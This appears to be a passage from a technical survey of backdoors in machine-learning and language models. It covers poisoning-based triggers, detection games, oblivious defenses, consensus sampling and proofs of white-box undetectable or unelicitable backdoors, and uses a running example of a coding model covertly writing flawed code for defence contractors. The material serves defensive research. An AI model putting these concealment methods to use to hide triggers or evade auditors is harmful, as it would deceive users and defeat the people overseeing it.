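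The last experiment covered three published attacks whose inventors wanted to evade detectors. As *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes them, Hidden Killer rewrites text to follow a rare sentence pattern, with a subordinate clause and a comma before the subject, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible or of poetry. The third attack, from *BITE* (2022), spreads a statistical pattern over many words. Kaneko averaged the results over the four models, again with 10,000 triggers:

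| Trigger | Fired on triggers | Fired on non-triggers | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pattern (Hidden Killer) | 84% | 12% | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 76% | 18% | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern (BITE) | 89% | 9% | 90% | 88% |

The defender again matched the attacker. These three rules are the closest in the paper to the one a coding model would need to recognise contractors by how they write, which suggests that such a rule would also be learnable. They also misfire far more often than a careful attacker would accept. If the 9% misfire rate held for ordinary prompts, a tester who knew nothing about the backdoor would have a 95% chance of seeing it fire within 32 prompts.

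### One example of a passphrase

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples from the attacker's own distribution D. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access does not provide these examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain by making triggers rare. His proof covers only reconstruction, not how to obtain triggers.

Finding a secret passphrase by guessing can be far harder than learning it from an example. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) analysed the search for one secret string among all 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A learner who can ask about any string may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions, because each "no" rules out only the string asked about, while a single "yes" reveals the secret. Similarly, a tester might need up to 10²⁵ blind guesses to find a random five-token passphrase, but only one example to learn it.

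Suppose the example is a 1,000-token prompt that contains the passphrase. The auditor can find where the passphrase ends in about ten runs by cutting the prompt short at different points, halving the range of possible endpoints each time. The auditor can then find where it begins in about ten more runs by cutting from the front. This assumes that the passphrase reliably triggers the payload and that the auditor can recognise the payload.

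Although a passphrase is among the easiest rules to reconstruct, it is among the hardest to find by testing. This is consistent with Kaneko's theorem, which does not guarantee that auditors can find every backdoor installed by poisoning.

The theorem's measure of error can also mislead, because a rule can have very low error and still miss every trigger. If D were ordinary traffic and triggers made up one request in a million, a defender could declare that no input is ever a trigger and be right 99.9999% of the time. Similarly, if Angluin's method for learning a secret string from random examples sees no positive example, it guesses any string it hasn't yet ruled out. That guess classifies almost every input correctly because the secret string hardly ever comes up. A reconstructed rule is useful only if it also recognises triggers, and the defender needs a sample with plenty of triggers to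 learn such a rule.

The attacker also needs such a sample, but can easily make one. If one request in a million contained a trigger, a defender would have to examine about ten billion requests to collect 10,000 triggers from traffic. The theorem leaves open whether auditors have quicker ways to get a first example.

In another respect, the theorem understates what a defender can do, because it assumes the defender has only random examples. An auditor with a working copy of the model can also choose inputs. Suppose somebody wrote Kaneko's dense rule directly into a model's weights. The auditor could submit a sequence with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else. Its weighted sum is the first secret weight, so the model's reaction shows whether that weight is at least 512. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 reveals the weight's remaining binary digits. Each secret weight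 takes ten queries, so the entire key takes 160.

*When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Kharitonov, cites an earlier proof that if one-way functions exist, some circuits remain unpredictable even to a learner who can ask about any input. An attacker who wanted protection against a white-box auditor would need a rule that is this hard to predict, but by Kaneko's theorem the attacker could not install it through labels.

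### Routes outside the definition

Kaneko's result is consistent with the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers install backdoors by other routes. His definition of poisoning also excludes training inputs tailored to the secret rule. According to his survey, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of the excluded routes. A buyer can therefore rely on the theorem only if the developer used no method other than poisoning.

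The definition is also narrower than the everyday meaning of "poisoning", which covers any tampering with the training data. It requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. Relaxing that condition can greatly change what a model learns. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers to add 16 numbers and give the remainder after division by 257. With random examples, 1.3% of answers were off by no more than 0.5% of 257. Adding easier examples with many zeros and changing the measure of error raised this to 99.8%. The sums had no secret weights, so this was not a backdoor, but an attacker who can label any input has the same freedom to choose training examples, which a defender with only a few captured triggers lacks.

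Training data can also contain more than labels, such as the intermediate steps of a calculation. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) studies transformers that learn the parity of a string of T bits. If the model sees only the final answers, the paper's bound on its error on new strings grows exponentially with T. If it also learns to write out the intermediate steps, the bound grows only linearly. Kaneko's definition allows extra material only if it can be computed efficiently from the labelled examples, and the intermediate steps of a secret calculation generally cannot be. An attacker who controls only the training data could therefore still fall outside the theorem, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way.

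## The case for defending without deciding whether the model is backdoored

Someone who runs a model can defend against a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They can check each input as it arrives and refuse to act on the model's answer if the input looks like a trigger. They can also use the model in a way that would stop a backdoor from working. Neither approach requires telling a backdoored model from a clean one, which cryptography can make infeasible. Researchers have proved that both approaches work in some settings, but each proof assumes limits on what the attacker can choose.

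### A game about a single input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe the judging of inputs as a game. The models give yes-or-no answers and belong to an agreed class F, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The attacker knows the defender's method. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest model f from F.
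2. Chance picks the trigger x\* by drawing one input from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f\* from F. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

The trigger rate is at most ε. The defender can see all the weights and collect the model's answers to other inputs from D, but has no clean copy to compare the model with. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

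In the running example, the defender has a coding model and one request, and must decide whether the request triggers a backdoor. This is easier than a tester's job of finding a trigger among all possible prompts, because if the request contains a trigger, the defender already has it.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

The attacker must commit to the honest model before learning the trigger, and this order is essential. Christiano and colleagues use a simple class of models, F, to show what goes wrong otherwise. For each string of n bits, F contains one model that outputs yes on that string and no on every other.

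If the attacker sees a random trigger before choosing f, they can choose an f that accepts only the trigger and an f\* that accepts only some other random string. These models disagree on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs. Whether the defender receives f or f\*, the model accepts one random string, and the input that comes with it is almost always an unrelated string that the model rejects. The two cases look the same, so even a defender with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess.

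If the attacker chooses f first and inputs are uniformly random, f almost certainly outputs no on the trigger, so f\* must output yes. The defender wins nearly every time by rejecting any input on which the model outputs yes.

A random passphrase fits this condition fairly well. But a state that wants flawed code to reach defence contractors chooses the trigger deliberately, so the game's guarantees do not cover a model that recognises contractors by how they write.

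### Predicting the answer and taking a vote

For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that models in F can label in every possible combination. Take the class of rules that say yes to every number above some cut-off. Such a rule can give a single number either label, but it cannot say yes to 3 and no to 5, so the class has VC dimension 1.

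The defence achieves this bound by predicting what an honest model would output. The defender records the suspect model's outputs on a sample of ordinary inputs and uses them to predict the honest model's output on the input in question. This works because the two models' outputs match on almost all inputs. If the prediction differs from the suspect model's actual output, the input is suspicious.

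The sample must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoored model misbehaves. With about 1/(5ε) inputs, where ε is the trigger rate, at most one sample in five contains such an input. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so the other samples outvote the bad ones. With enough votes, the defender loses the game with probability at most about 15 × VC(F) × ε. For a class with VC dimension 100 and a trigger rate of one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs and the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time.

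No method can do much better. Let d be the VC dimension of F. The attacker takes d inputs that F can label in every combination, gives d − 1 of them a probability of ε each, and labels them at random. Changing the label of one of these rare inputs is undetectable, because the defender can't infer the original label from the others. With probability (d − 1)ε, the trigger is one of the rare inputs, and the defender can only guess whether its label was changed.

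### The bound for ten billion parameters

The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least of the same order as its number of weights, so 10¹⁰ is a low figure for a model with ten billion parameters. With that figure, if one input in a million is a trigger, VC(F) × ε is 10,000. The second term of the formula is then far below zero, and the guaranteed confidence is 1/2, no better than a coin toss. The guarantee from the voting method rises above 1/2 only if fewer than about one input in 300 billion is a trigger.

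The theorem is more favourable for the passphrases that testers have almost no hope of finding. If inputs are random strings of five tokens and one string is the trigger, ε is 10⁻²⁵ and VC(F) × ε is 10⁻¹⁵. In principle, a defender could recognise the passphrase almost every time it arrived. However, a real defender could not use this guarantee at this scale, because the proof needs about three trillion of the model's answers for each vote to cut the chance of losing to 1%, and its prediction method takes exponential time.

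The VC dimension describes the worst case, and large networks usually learn from far fewer examples than it suggests. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender who averages the answers of many models close to the suspect one. This defender can check whether the averages are accurate for the suspect model, and may then get a better guarantee than in the worst case.

### What a defender with limited time can do

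If an efficient algorithm can learn the models in a class from labelled examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead of the slow predictor. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, as long as triggers are rare enough.

Some defences are faster than learning. A decision tree checks single bits of the input, one at a time, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. For random inputs, Christiano and colleagues' defender counts the checks and flags the input if there were many. Suppose the honest tree reaches a leaf on the trigger after j checks and the backdoored tree after k. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all the checked bits, which is at least a 2^−(j+k) share of inputs. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, j + k must be at least 40, so one of the trees made at least 20 checks. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves,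 at most about 0.1% of random inputs get that far, so a long path almost always means that the tree is backdoored.

This defence examines how the model reached its answer, but the same approach may not work for neural networks, because rare inputs do not always cause rare internal activity. Christiano and colleagues give two logical formulas whose outputs differ on exactly one input. In the backdoored formula, every gate (a basic step such as "and" or "or") still receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor that looks for unusual patterns at single gates would detect nothing when the trigger arrives.

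Efficient defence is impossible for programs in general if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it computes. Given two programs of the same size that do the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues report that cryptographers, relying on well-founded assumptions, believe such obfuscators exist, but that constructions based on these obfuscators remain far from practical. Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to hide backdoors from auditors who read the weights.

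In the impossibility proof, the honest model computes a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The backdoored model contains a reduced key, which works on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the correct answer there. It also stores a wrong answer for the trigger. The proof compares both models with a third, which uses the reduced key but stores the right answer. This third model behaves exactly like the honest one, so nobody can tell those two apart after obfuscation. Nobody can distinguish the third model from the backdoored one either, because checking the stored answer requires the full key. The defender therefore cannot distinguish the honest model from the backdoored one, even if they have the trigger.

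Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce this construction, though a trained network may be hard to understand for less formal reasons. They add that a defender with the full key could easily recognise the trigger. A defender with records of how a model was built can therefore overcome even perfect obfuscation, but users of open-weight models seldom have those records.

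### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies how to neutralise backdoors. It compares neutralising them to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means keeping only the remainder after division by n. P gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and the user does not know which. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

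P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The random number cancels out, because (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 40, the program computes 37 + 40 = 77 and 85 − 40 = 45, then adds them to get 122, which is 22 modulo 100. Tampering with the answer to 37 + 85 would not matter, because the user never asked for that sum.

All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. For large n, 301 repetitions bring the chance of error below one in 10,000.

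The example relies on the errors being scattered at random. An attacker who corrupted every sum starting with 37 would defeat it, because the first step always includes x. In the constructions that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove secure against a malicious supplier, each query on its own looks like a random draw from the ordinary population. A model that is accurate on that population will therefore usually answer correctly, wherever the attacker placed the errors.

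Their strongest result applies when the true rule is close to a "Fourier-heavy" function of random bits. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, and in a Fourier-heavy function every parity that appears has a weight above some threshold. Examples include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of the bits. The defender queries the suspect model to find these parities, then estimates their weights from honest labelled data. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the queries reveal all the right parities and no false ones, so the defender ends up with practically the same clean model whoever supplied the original.

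For rules that are close to linear, the defender can correct one answer at a time. To find the value at x\*, they query the model at two other points on a random line through x\* and extend the trend to x\*. They repeat this on other lines and take the median. This method requires no honest data, but small errors in the model's answers can grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. For polynomials of degree d in n variables, the errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ, which is about 700 billion for 1,000 variables and degree 3.

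Both the linear and polynomial results assume that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, one without dents or holes. Some assumption of this kind about the task is necessary, because if the true labels follow no pattern, correct answers on other inputs don't help determine the answer at x\*, and cleaning the model is as hard as training a new one.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their assumptions with those of the game studied by Christiano and colleagues. In the game, the attacker chooses the population of inputs and the honest model, but the trigger is picked at random. In *Oblivious Defense*, the attacker may target any input but doesn't choose the population or the true rule. These assumptions better fit a foreign coding model, whose supplier chooses the triggers but not what counts as secure code. However, the defense needs a task with the right structure, and *Oblivious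 Defense* leaves open whether such structure is common in real data. A sum can be rebuilt from other sums, but it is hard to see how anyone could work out a secure login page from a model's answers to random, unrelated requests.

### Adding noise to the input

In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a simpler way to neutralise them. Instead of running the model h on the input x alone, the user averages its scores over many noisy copies of x:

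h̃(x) = average of h(x + t)

where t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. If the scores lie between −1 and 1, the averaged model satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − x′‖.

This holds for every model, including one that an attacker designed. If the trigger x′ is close to the original input x, it can no longer change the score much.

To choose σ, the user has to know how far the backdoor moves an input. The Fourier-feature key that changes a hundred numbers out of a million has length 20, so limiting its effect on the score to 1 requires a σ of about 77. Noise also makes the model less accurate. If the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the theorem limits the added error to 2Lσ√N for N input numbers, which is about 154,000 × L here. Keeping this bound below 0.1 requires L to be less than a millionth. The actual error may be smaller, and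 the user can measure it on honest data.

An attacker who knows σ, the noise level used in smoothing, can make the backdoor respond only to larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes, which allow a message to survive some damage, could make the signature backdoor tolerate noise. Smoothing also assumes that the model is mostly right near the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker can target one input by corrupting the model's answers to all nearby inputs, which makes their average wrong too.

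Text has no exact equivalent of Gaussian noise, but a user could delete random tokens from the prompt. If a signature covers a whole 1,000-token prompt, deleting each token with probability 1% leaves the prompt intact only about once in 23,000 runs. A trigger based on a contractor's general style would usually survive, because signs of that style are spread throughout the prompt.

### Proof of honest training

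Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss verified training, in which the developer supplies a cryptographic proof that they ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The customer can check the proof with much less work than repeating the training would take. A valid proof would rule out a signature check that somebody added after training.

It would rule out the white-box backdoors only if the random numbers were also drawn honestly. If the customer does not supply the numbers, the developer could draw them and prove that it did so honestly, or a group of servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

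Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious difficulty when the customer is buying expertise as well as computing power, because then there is no agreed training procedure to verify. A company that downloads a finished model from a foreign developer is in this position. It would need the developer's cooperation to verify the training, and a developer under state direction could refuse.

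Even a valid proof would not show that the data were clean, because a developer could honestly train on poisoned examples. Verification would still help by ruling out other ways to install a backdoor. That would leave poisoning, and Kaneko proved that a defender with suitable labelled examples can recover a rule that poisoning installed.

### From labels to generated text

Voting works for labels because two different labels cannot both be right. But when a request has many valid answers, two honest models may give different ones. Two coding models, for example, will almost never write the same login page word for word. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) encounter this limit in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, which studies a related problem where an attacker sends hostile inputs to a model that the defender trained. Their defender can treat disagreement between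 two classifiers as a sign of error, but that argument does not carry over directly to requests with many valid answers.

Gluch and colleagues find a theoretical advantage in acting after the input arrives. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a text-like task on which extra computation at that point resists attacks that would defeat any fixed model with the same training budget. But they built the task for the proof, and they assume that the defender trained the model and can trust that training, which is not true of someone who buys a foreign model.

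Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a closer substitute for voting. They compare how probable several models find the same output. The user has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and does not need to know which. The procedure draws an output y from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities of y) / (average of all k probabilities of y).

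If the procedure rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer. Suppose a backdoored model produces a particular flawed page with probability 0.5, while two honest models would each produce it with probability one in a billion. With k = 3 and s = 2, the procedure accepts that page about six times in a billion. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of the three models.

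For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. Nobody has to define the set in advance or recognise its members, which helps when the payload is insecure code. The guarantee is weak for flaws that honest models also produce often. If R is 4 and honest models produce a flaw in 20% of pages, the limit is 80%. For a specific flaw they produce in one page in 10,000, it is four in 10,000.

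The main difficulty is that models without backdoors seldom assign similar probabilities to the same long text. Suppose three such models give a good login page probabilities of 10⁻⁴⁰, 10⁻⁴⁵ and 10⁻⁶⁰ because they tend to use different names and layouts. The procedure accepts the page about once in 67,000 tries. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between models may shrink exponentially with the length of the output, so the procedure would almost always return no answer. It is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified outputs.

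The experiments used random bit strings and images. In the image test, one of three sources hid a credit card number in each picture it produced. Across 30 prompts, the procedure never returned a picture from that source. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and answered all of them with R = 4. The sources were much more alike than separately developed language models would be, because the two honest ones were the same image model.

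A user could increase the overlap by choosing closely related models, but these are also more likely to share a backdoor. Three coding assistants from different companies may all be built on the same Qwen model. If that model contained a backdoor that survived the companies' changes, all three could produce the same flawed login page.

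## What the proofs count as a clean model, and whether language models fit

Every proof that a backdoor is undetectable compares the backdoored model with a clean reference, a set of honest models that the researchers choose. If an auditor has a narrower definition of a clean model, the proof doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will escape that auditor. Researchers have extended the white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues to deeper networks, pre-trained image classifiers and language models, partly by choosing references that many auditors would not accept as clean.

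A password check shows why the choice of clean model matters. Suppose a model runs part of each input through a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a 128-bit seed into 256 bits, and activates the payload if the result matches a 256-bit number stored in its weights. The backdoored version stores the generator's output for a secret seed, which acts as the password, while the reference version stores a random number. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, so a random one almost certainly has no password and the check never passes. No efficient auditor can tell the two versions apart, because that would require distinguishing the generator's output from random bits. The backdoor is therefore white-box undetectable relative to this reference version, but anyone who reads either version can see the password check and refuse to use the model.

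A proof of undetectability limits only the difference between how often an auditor flags backdoored models and how often they flag reference models. An auditor who flags every model of both kinds has a difference of zero and still catches every backdoor. The false alarms on reference models don't matter if honest developers never release such models.

### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) hides a check of this kind with indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes two programs that do the same thing look alike. Its clean reference is an "honest obfuscated pipeline", in which the developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of simple logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, turns the result back into a neural network and releases that network. The backdoored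 model goes through the same process with the check added.

The proof first replaces the live check, which some inputs can trigger, with a dead check that no input can trigger. No efficient auditor can notice the change. A circuit with a dead check gives the same output on every input as a circuit with no check, so no efficient auditor can tell those two apart after obfuscation. An efficient auditor who could distinguish the backdoored model from the honest one would therefore have to break either the pseudorandom generator or the obfuscator. Adding a digital signature to the check also makes the backdoor non-replicable, unlike the white-box backdoor built on Fourier features.

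The theorem covers any training method, as long as the trained model is then obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues doubt that white-box undetectability is possible for every training procedure without a restriction like this. For example, a procedure with public data and no randomness produces exactly one model, so an auditor who repeats the training can spot any change.

The method can also hide a complex payload. When the check passes, the network can switch to a different model, such as one that writes flawed login pages. If the check can never pass, the second model never runs, so obfuscation conceals it too. However, this works only for circuits of equal size, so the clean reference model would need padding to match the hidden second model.

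Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the clean models in this result must contain obfuscated circuits. Someone who downloads a coding model expects a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with the usual kinds of layers. A network whose structure followed the gates of an obfuscated circuit would look wrong immediately, whether or not it had a backdoor.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which hides a secret code in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. They need this because text lacks the low-order bits that can carry a trigger unnoticed in an image. They do not build such a function. This version also drops the signature, and they leave open how to define and achieve non-replicability for text. They describe all their constructions as purely theoretical.

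### A noisy copy of a trained classifier

A pre-trained image classifier is one fixed list of numbers, and nobody has a formula for the probability that training would produce that list. Choudhary and colleagues therefore define a distribution of clean models by adding Gaussian noise to some weights in the trained classifier's last layers. The backdoored version has the same noise plus extra variation along a secret sparse direction. Once the original weights are subtracted, telling the two apart is exactly the sparse PCA problem.

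The guarantee holds even for an auditor who has the original weights. By subtracting them from the model's current weights, the auditor can tell that somebody has altered the model, but not whether the alteration includes a backdoor. An auditor who defines "clean" as "identical to the original" would reject the altered model with or without a backdoor.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the backdoor on three architectures and three sets of small images. On CIFAR-10, adding the trigger sent more than 93% of images to the attacker's chosen class with every architecture. On house numbers and traffic signs, the success rate ranged from 61% to 96%. They report that the backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, though their detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1.

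They also ran three published detectors on ten backdoored models and ten reference models in each setting. The detectors' average advantage, the absolute difference between the shares of backdoored and reference models flagged, was 0.12. Overall, the detectors did no better than flagging models by coin toss, which would give an average advantage of about 0.18 because chance differences in either direction count as positive.

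Measuring accuracy is a simpler test and works better. Noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.24 points. For ResNet-18 models on house numbers, accuracy averaged 94.3% for the reference models and 85.2% for the backdoored ones. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could pick out many of the backdoored models without examining any weights.

The theorem seems to rule this out, but the tested backdoors were much stronger than it allows at these sizes. Let θ be the variance of the planted component divided by the variance of the noise. The theorem requires θ to be small compared with

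k√(log d / c)

where d is the number of inputs to the layer, k is the number of coordinates in the secret direction, and c is the number of weight columns altered. For ResNet-18, d is 512, k is 22 and c is 10, which gives about 17. In the experiments, θ was between about 9,000 and 26,000. Choudhary and colleagues note that θ/k did not grow systematically with the size of the layer, which is compatible with the theorem's condition as layers become extremely large. That gives no assurance at 512 inputs.

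An auditor with the original weights could detect the planted component by measuring how far each column of weights moved. Noise moves a column of 512 weights by a squared distance of about 512, measured in units of the noise variance, and this varies by about 32 from column to column. The planted component adds at least 9,000 on average. If θ were well below 17, the addition would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation, but the experiments do not show that a backdoor that weak would still work.

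### Is the noisy copy a fair reference?

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that training would not naturally produce a classifier with added noise. The proof compares the backdoored model with the noisy copy, so it does not show whether an auditor could distinguish either from an ordinary trained classifier.

The best reply is Choudhary and colleagues' own argument that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it behaves. If the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, it is just as clean, and any sound detector must pass it. A detector that cannot distinguish the backdoored version from the noisy copy must then pass the backdoored version too. On this view, it doesn't matter whether anybody would release the noisy copy. In the tests, the copy gave the same answer as the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of images, so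 the premise holds approximately.

This reply works against a detector that has to be right about every conceivable model, but that standard is too strict for an auditor. By the same reasoning, a detector would have to pass a model with a visible password check. If no input can trigger the check, the model behaves exactly like one without it, so a sound detector would have to pass it. The detector would then also have to pass a model with a working check, because it couldn't tell the two apart. A sensible auditor would reject both and accept the false alarm on the first.

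How well the reference works in practice depends on how many honest releases look like it. Rounding weights to save memory also introduces small errors, so a little noise may have an innocent explanation. An auditor without the original weights may also be unable to tell that anyone has added noise. If so, the noisy copy would be a good reference, but someone would have to show this separately.

Eggen and colleagues compare their own backdoor with ordinary trained classifiers, which is the comparison an auditor would want. Their backdoor strengthens a direction that the classifier already uses to separate two classes, such as ships and trucks. The direction isn't random, and they accept that a strong auditor could estimate it, so the sparse PCA argument no longer applies. They conjecture, but have not proved, that for some settings no practical test can tell the altered weights from ordinary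 ones. They cannot yet say which settings, and they assume that the auditor cannot train clean models for comparison.

The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes on two architectures. The triggers made the backdoored models classify 85% to 100% of source-class images as the target class. Neural Cleanse, a standard detector, missed all 16 backdoors. The same triggers worked on clean models at rates from 0% to 96%. In the most extreme case, the backdoor raised the success rate only from 96% to 100%, so the trigger was mostly an ordinary adversarial example.

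Eggen and colleagues say that a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has. Trained weights are far from independent random numbers. They contain a few dominant directions that reflect the training data, and a planted direction might be mistaken for one of these. But a cryptographic reduction has to turn a hard problem into weights that follow the right distribution, which is difficult without knowing that distribution.

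### A frozen random layer

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this difficulty by keeping the first layer random. This layer is a fixed matrix of Gaussian numbers that compresses n inputs into m values, where m is much smaller than n. Training can adjust the later layers as long as they are bi-Lipschitz, meaning they neither stretch nor shrink the differences between inputs too much. The clean reference is the set of honestly trained models with the same kind of first layer.

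Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, so the guarantee holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing time. This is possible because honest random matrices already have the kind of key the attacker wants, a list of +1s and −1s that the matrix maps almost to zero. Finding a key for a given matrix is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard, but an attacker can choose the key first and then draw a matrix that fits it. This slightly favours matrices with many keys. Most of the proof goes into showing that the number of keys varies too little for the bias to matter.

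When a matrix compresses n inputs into m values, any auditor's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 million inputs and 10,000 values, that is around 1%. The researchers' demonstration compressed images of 784 pixels into 256 values, for which the formula gives 0.57, so the limit does little to protect the backdoor from detection at that size. They also describe a fast test that comes close to the limit by adding up the squares of the weights, which tend to be slightly smaller in a backdoored matrix.

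Adding the key to any input produces a different input with almost the same output, which nobody without the key can efficiently do. In a small test with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted key gave an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods reached 0.03. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover keys this strong, though Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would detect them.

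But the key does not let its holder choose the output. A bank customer could change an application without changing its score, but could not use the key to turn a rejection into an approval. The key also would not make a coding model write flawed code for a contractor. The condition on later layers excludes ordinary classifiers too, because a layer that reduces hundreds of values to ten class scores erases many differences. The demonstration therefore used a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparing images.

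### Hard to trigger is different from hard to detect

*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) works directly with transformers. According to Eggen and colleagues, no auditor with limited computing time can activate the backdoor, even with all the weights, but the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. It builds cryptographic functions into the weights as ready-made modules instead of training them in.

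This guarantee is about eliciting the backdoor's behavior, so it doesn't need a clean model for comparison. An auditor who noticed the cryptographic modules could reject the model without seeing the payload, but one who relied on making the model misbehave would fail.

The five works therefore offer different kinds of protection:

| Work | Type of model | Assumption | Clean reference | Property |
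|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any trained network after obfuscation; language models if prompts can carry a hidden code | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Honest models obfuscated in the same way | White-box undetectable; non-replicable for classifiers |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | The built-in cryptography is secure | Not needed | Hard to elicit with white-box access; not white-box undetectable |
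| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | Trained weights plus Gaussian noise | White-box undetectable in the limit of large layers |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | No practical test separates the two weight distributions | Ordinary trained classifiers | Conjectured to be undetectable |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks with a frozen, compressing random first layer | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's power | Honest models with the same kind of first layer | Statistically close, even given all the weights |

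### What a trained transformer has and lacks

The coding model in the running example is a transformer trained end to end, meaning gradient descent adjusts every layer. It meets the conditions of the black-box theorem, which allows any trained model as the clean reference, but the white-box theorems fit it less well.

A language model has no frozen random layer, so the 2022 constructions do not cover it. The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues requires discrete inputs, which language models take, but it also requires a first layer that compresses the input with a frozen random matrix, followed by bi-Lipschitz layers. A language model's first layer instead looks up a learned list of numbers for each token. Its later layers are not bi-Lipschitz because transformers repeatedly rescale their internal values to a standard size, so two sets of values that differ only in size come out practically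 the same.

The result of Choudhary and colleagues comes closer to fitting language models, because they end in a fully connected layer that scores every possible next token. Their argument that the noisy copy is clean requires the top score to lead by a clear margin on almost every input. That is reasonable for pictures of ships and trucks, but a language model often has several good ways to continue a sentence or a program. Small disagreements also add up over a long output. If noise changed the top choice for only 0.03% of tokens, a 1,000-token program would come out unchanged about 74% of the time. Otherwise, the noisy copy would write a different program, perhaps an equally good one, and we could no longer call the copy clean on the grounds that it gives the same answers.

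Choudhary and colleagues say their undetectability proof does not depend on the task, but they leave open whether usable triggers exist for text, which can change only by whole tokens. Eggen and colleagues add that the proof relies on ReLU units, while many modern networks use smoother alternatives.

Obfuscation has the fewest difficulties in theory. A language model's inputs and outputs are already discrete, so the model converts easily into a circuit. But the buyer would receive an obfuscated network, not the transformer that the developer trained, so none of these white-box theorems covers a coding model released in its ordinary form.

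A theorem that covered language models would have to define the clean model by its training procedure, including the data. If the definition allowed any data, a model honestly trained on poisoned examples would count as clean. Even with a precise definition, the buyer of an open-weight model could not reproduce the clean model without the training data. The theorem would also have to state what the auditor can compare the model with. Coding models often build on an earlier published model, and a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who sees only the final weights may be detectable to someone who also has the earlier ones.

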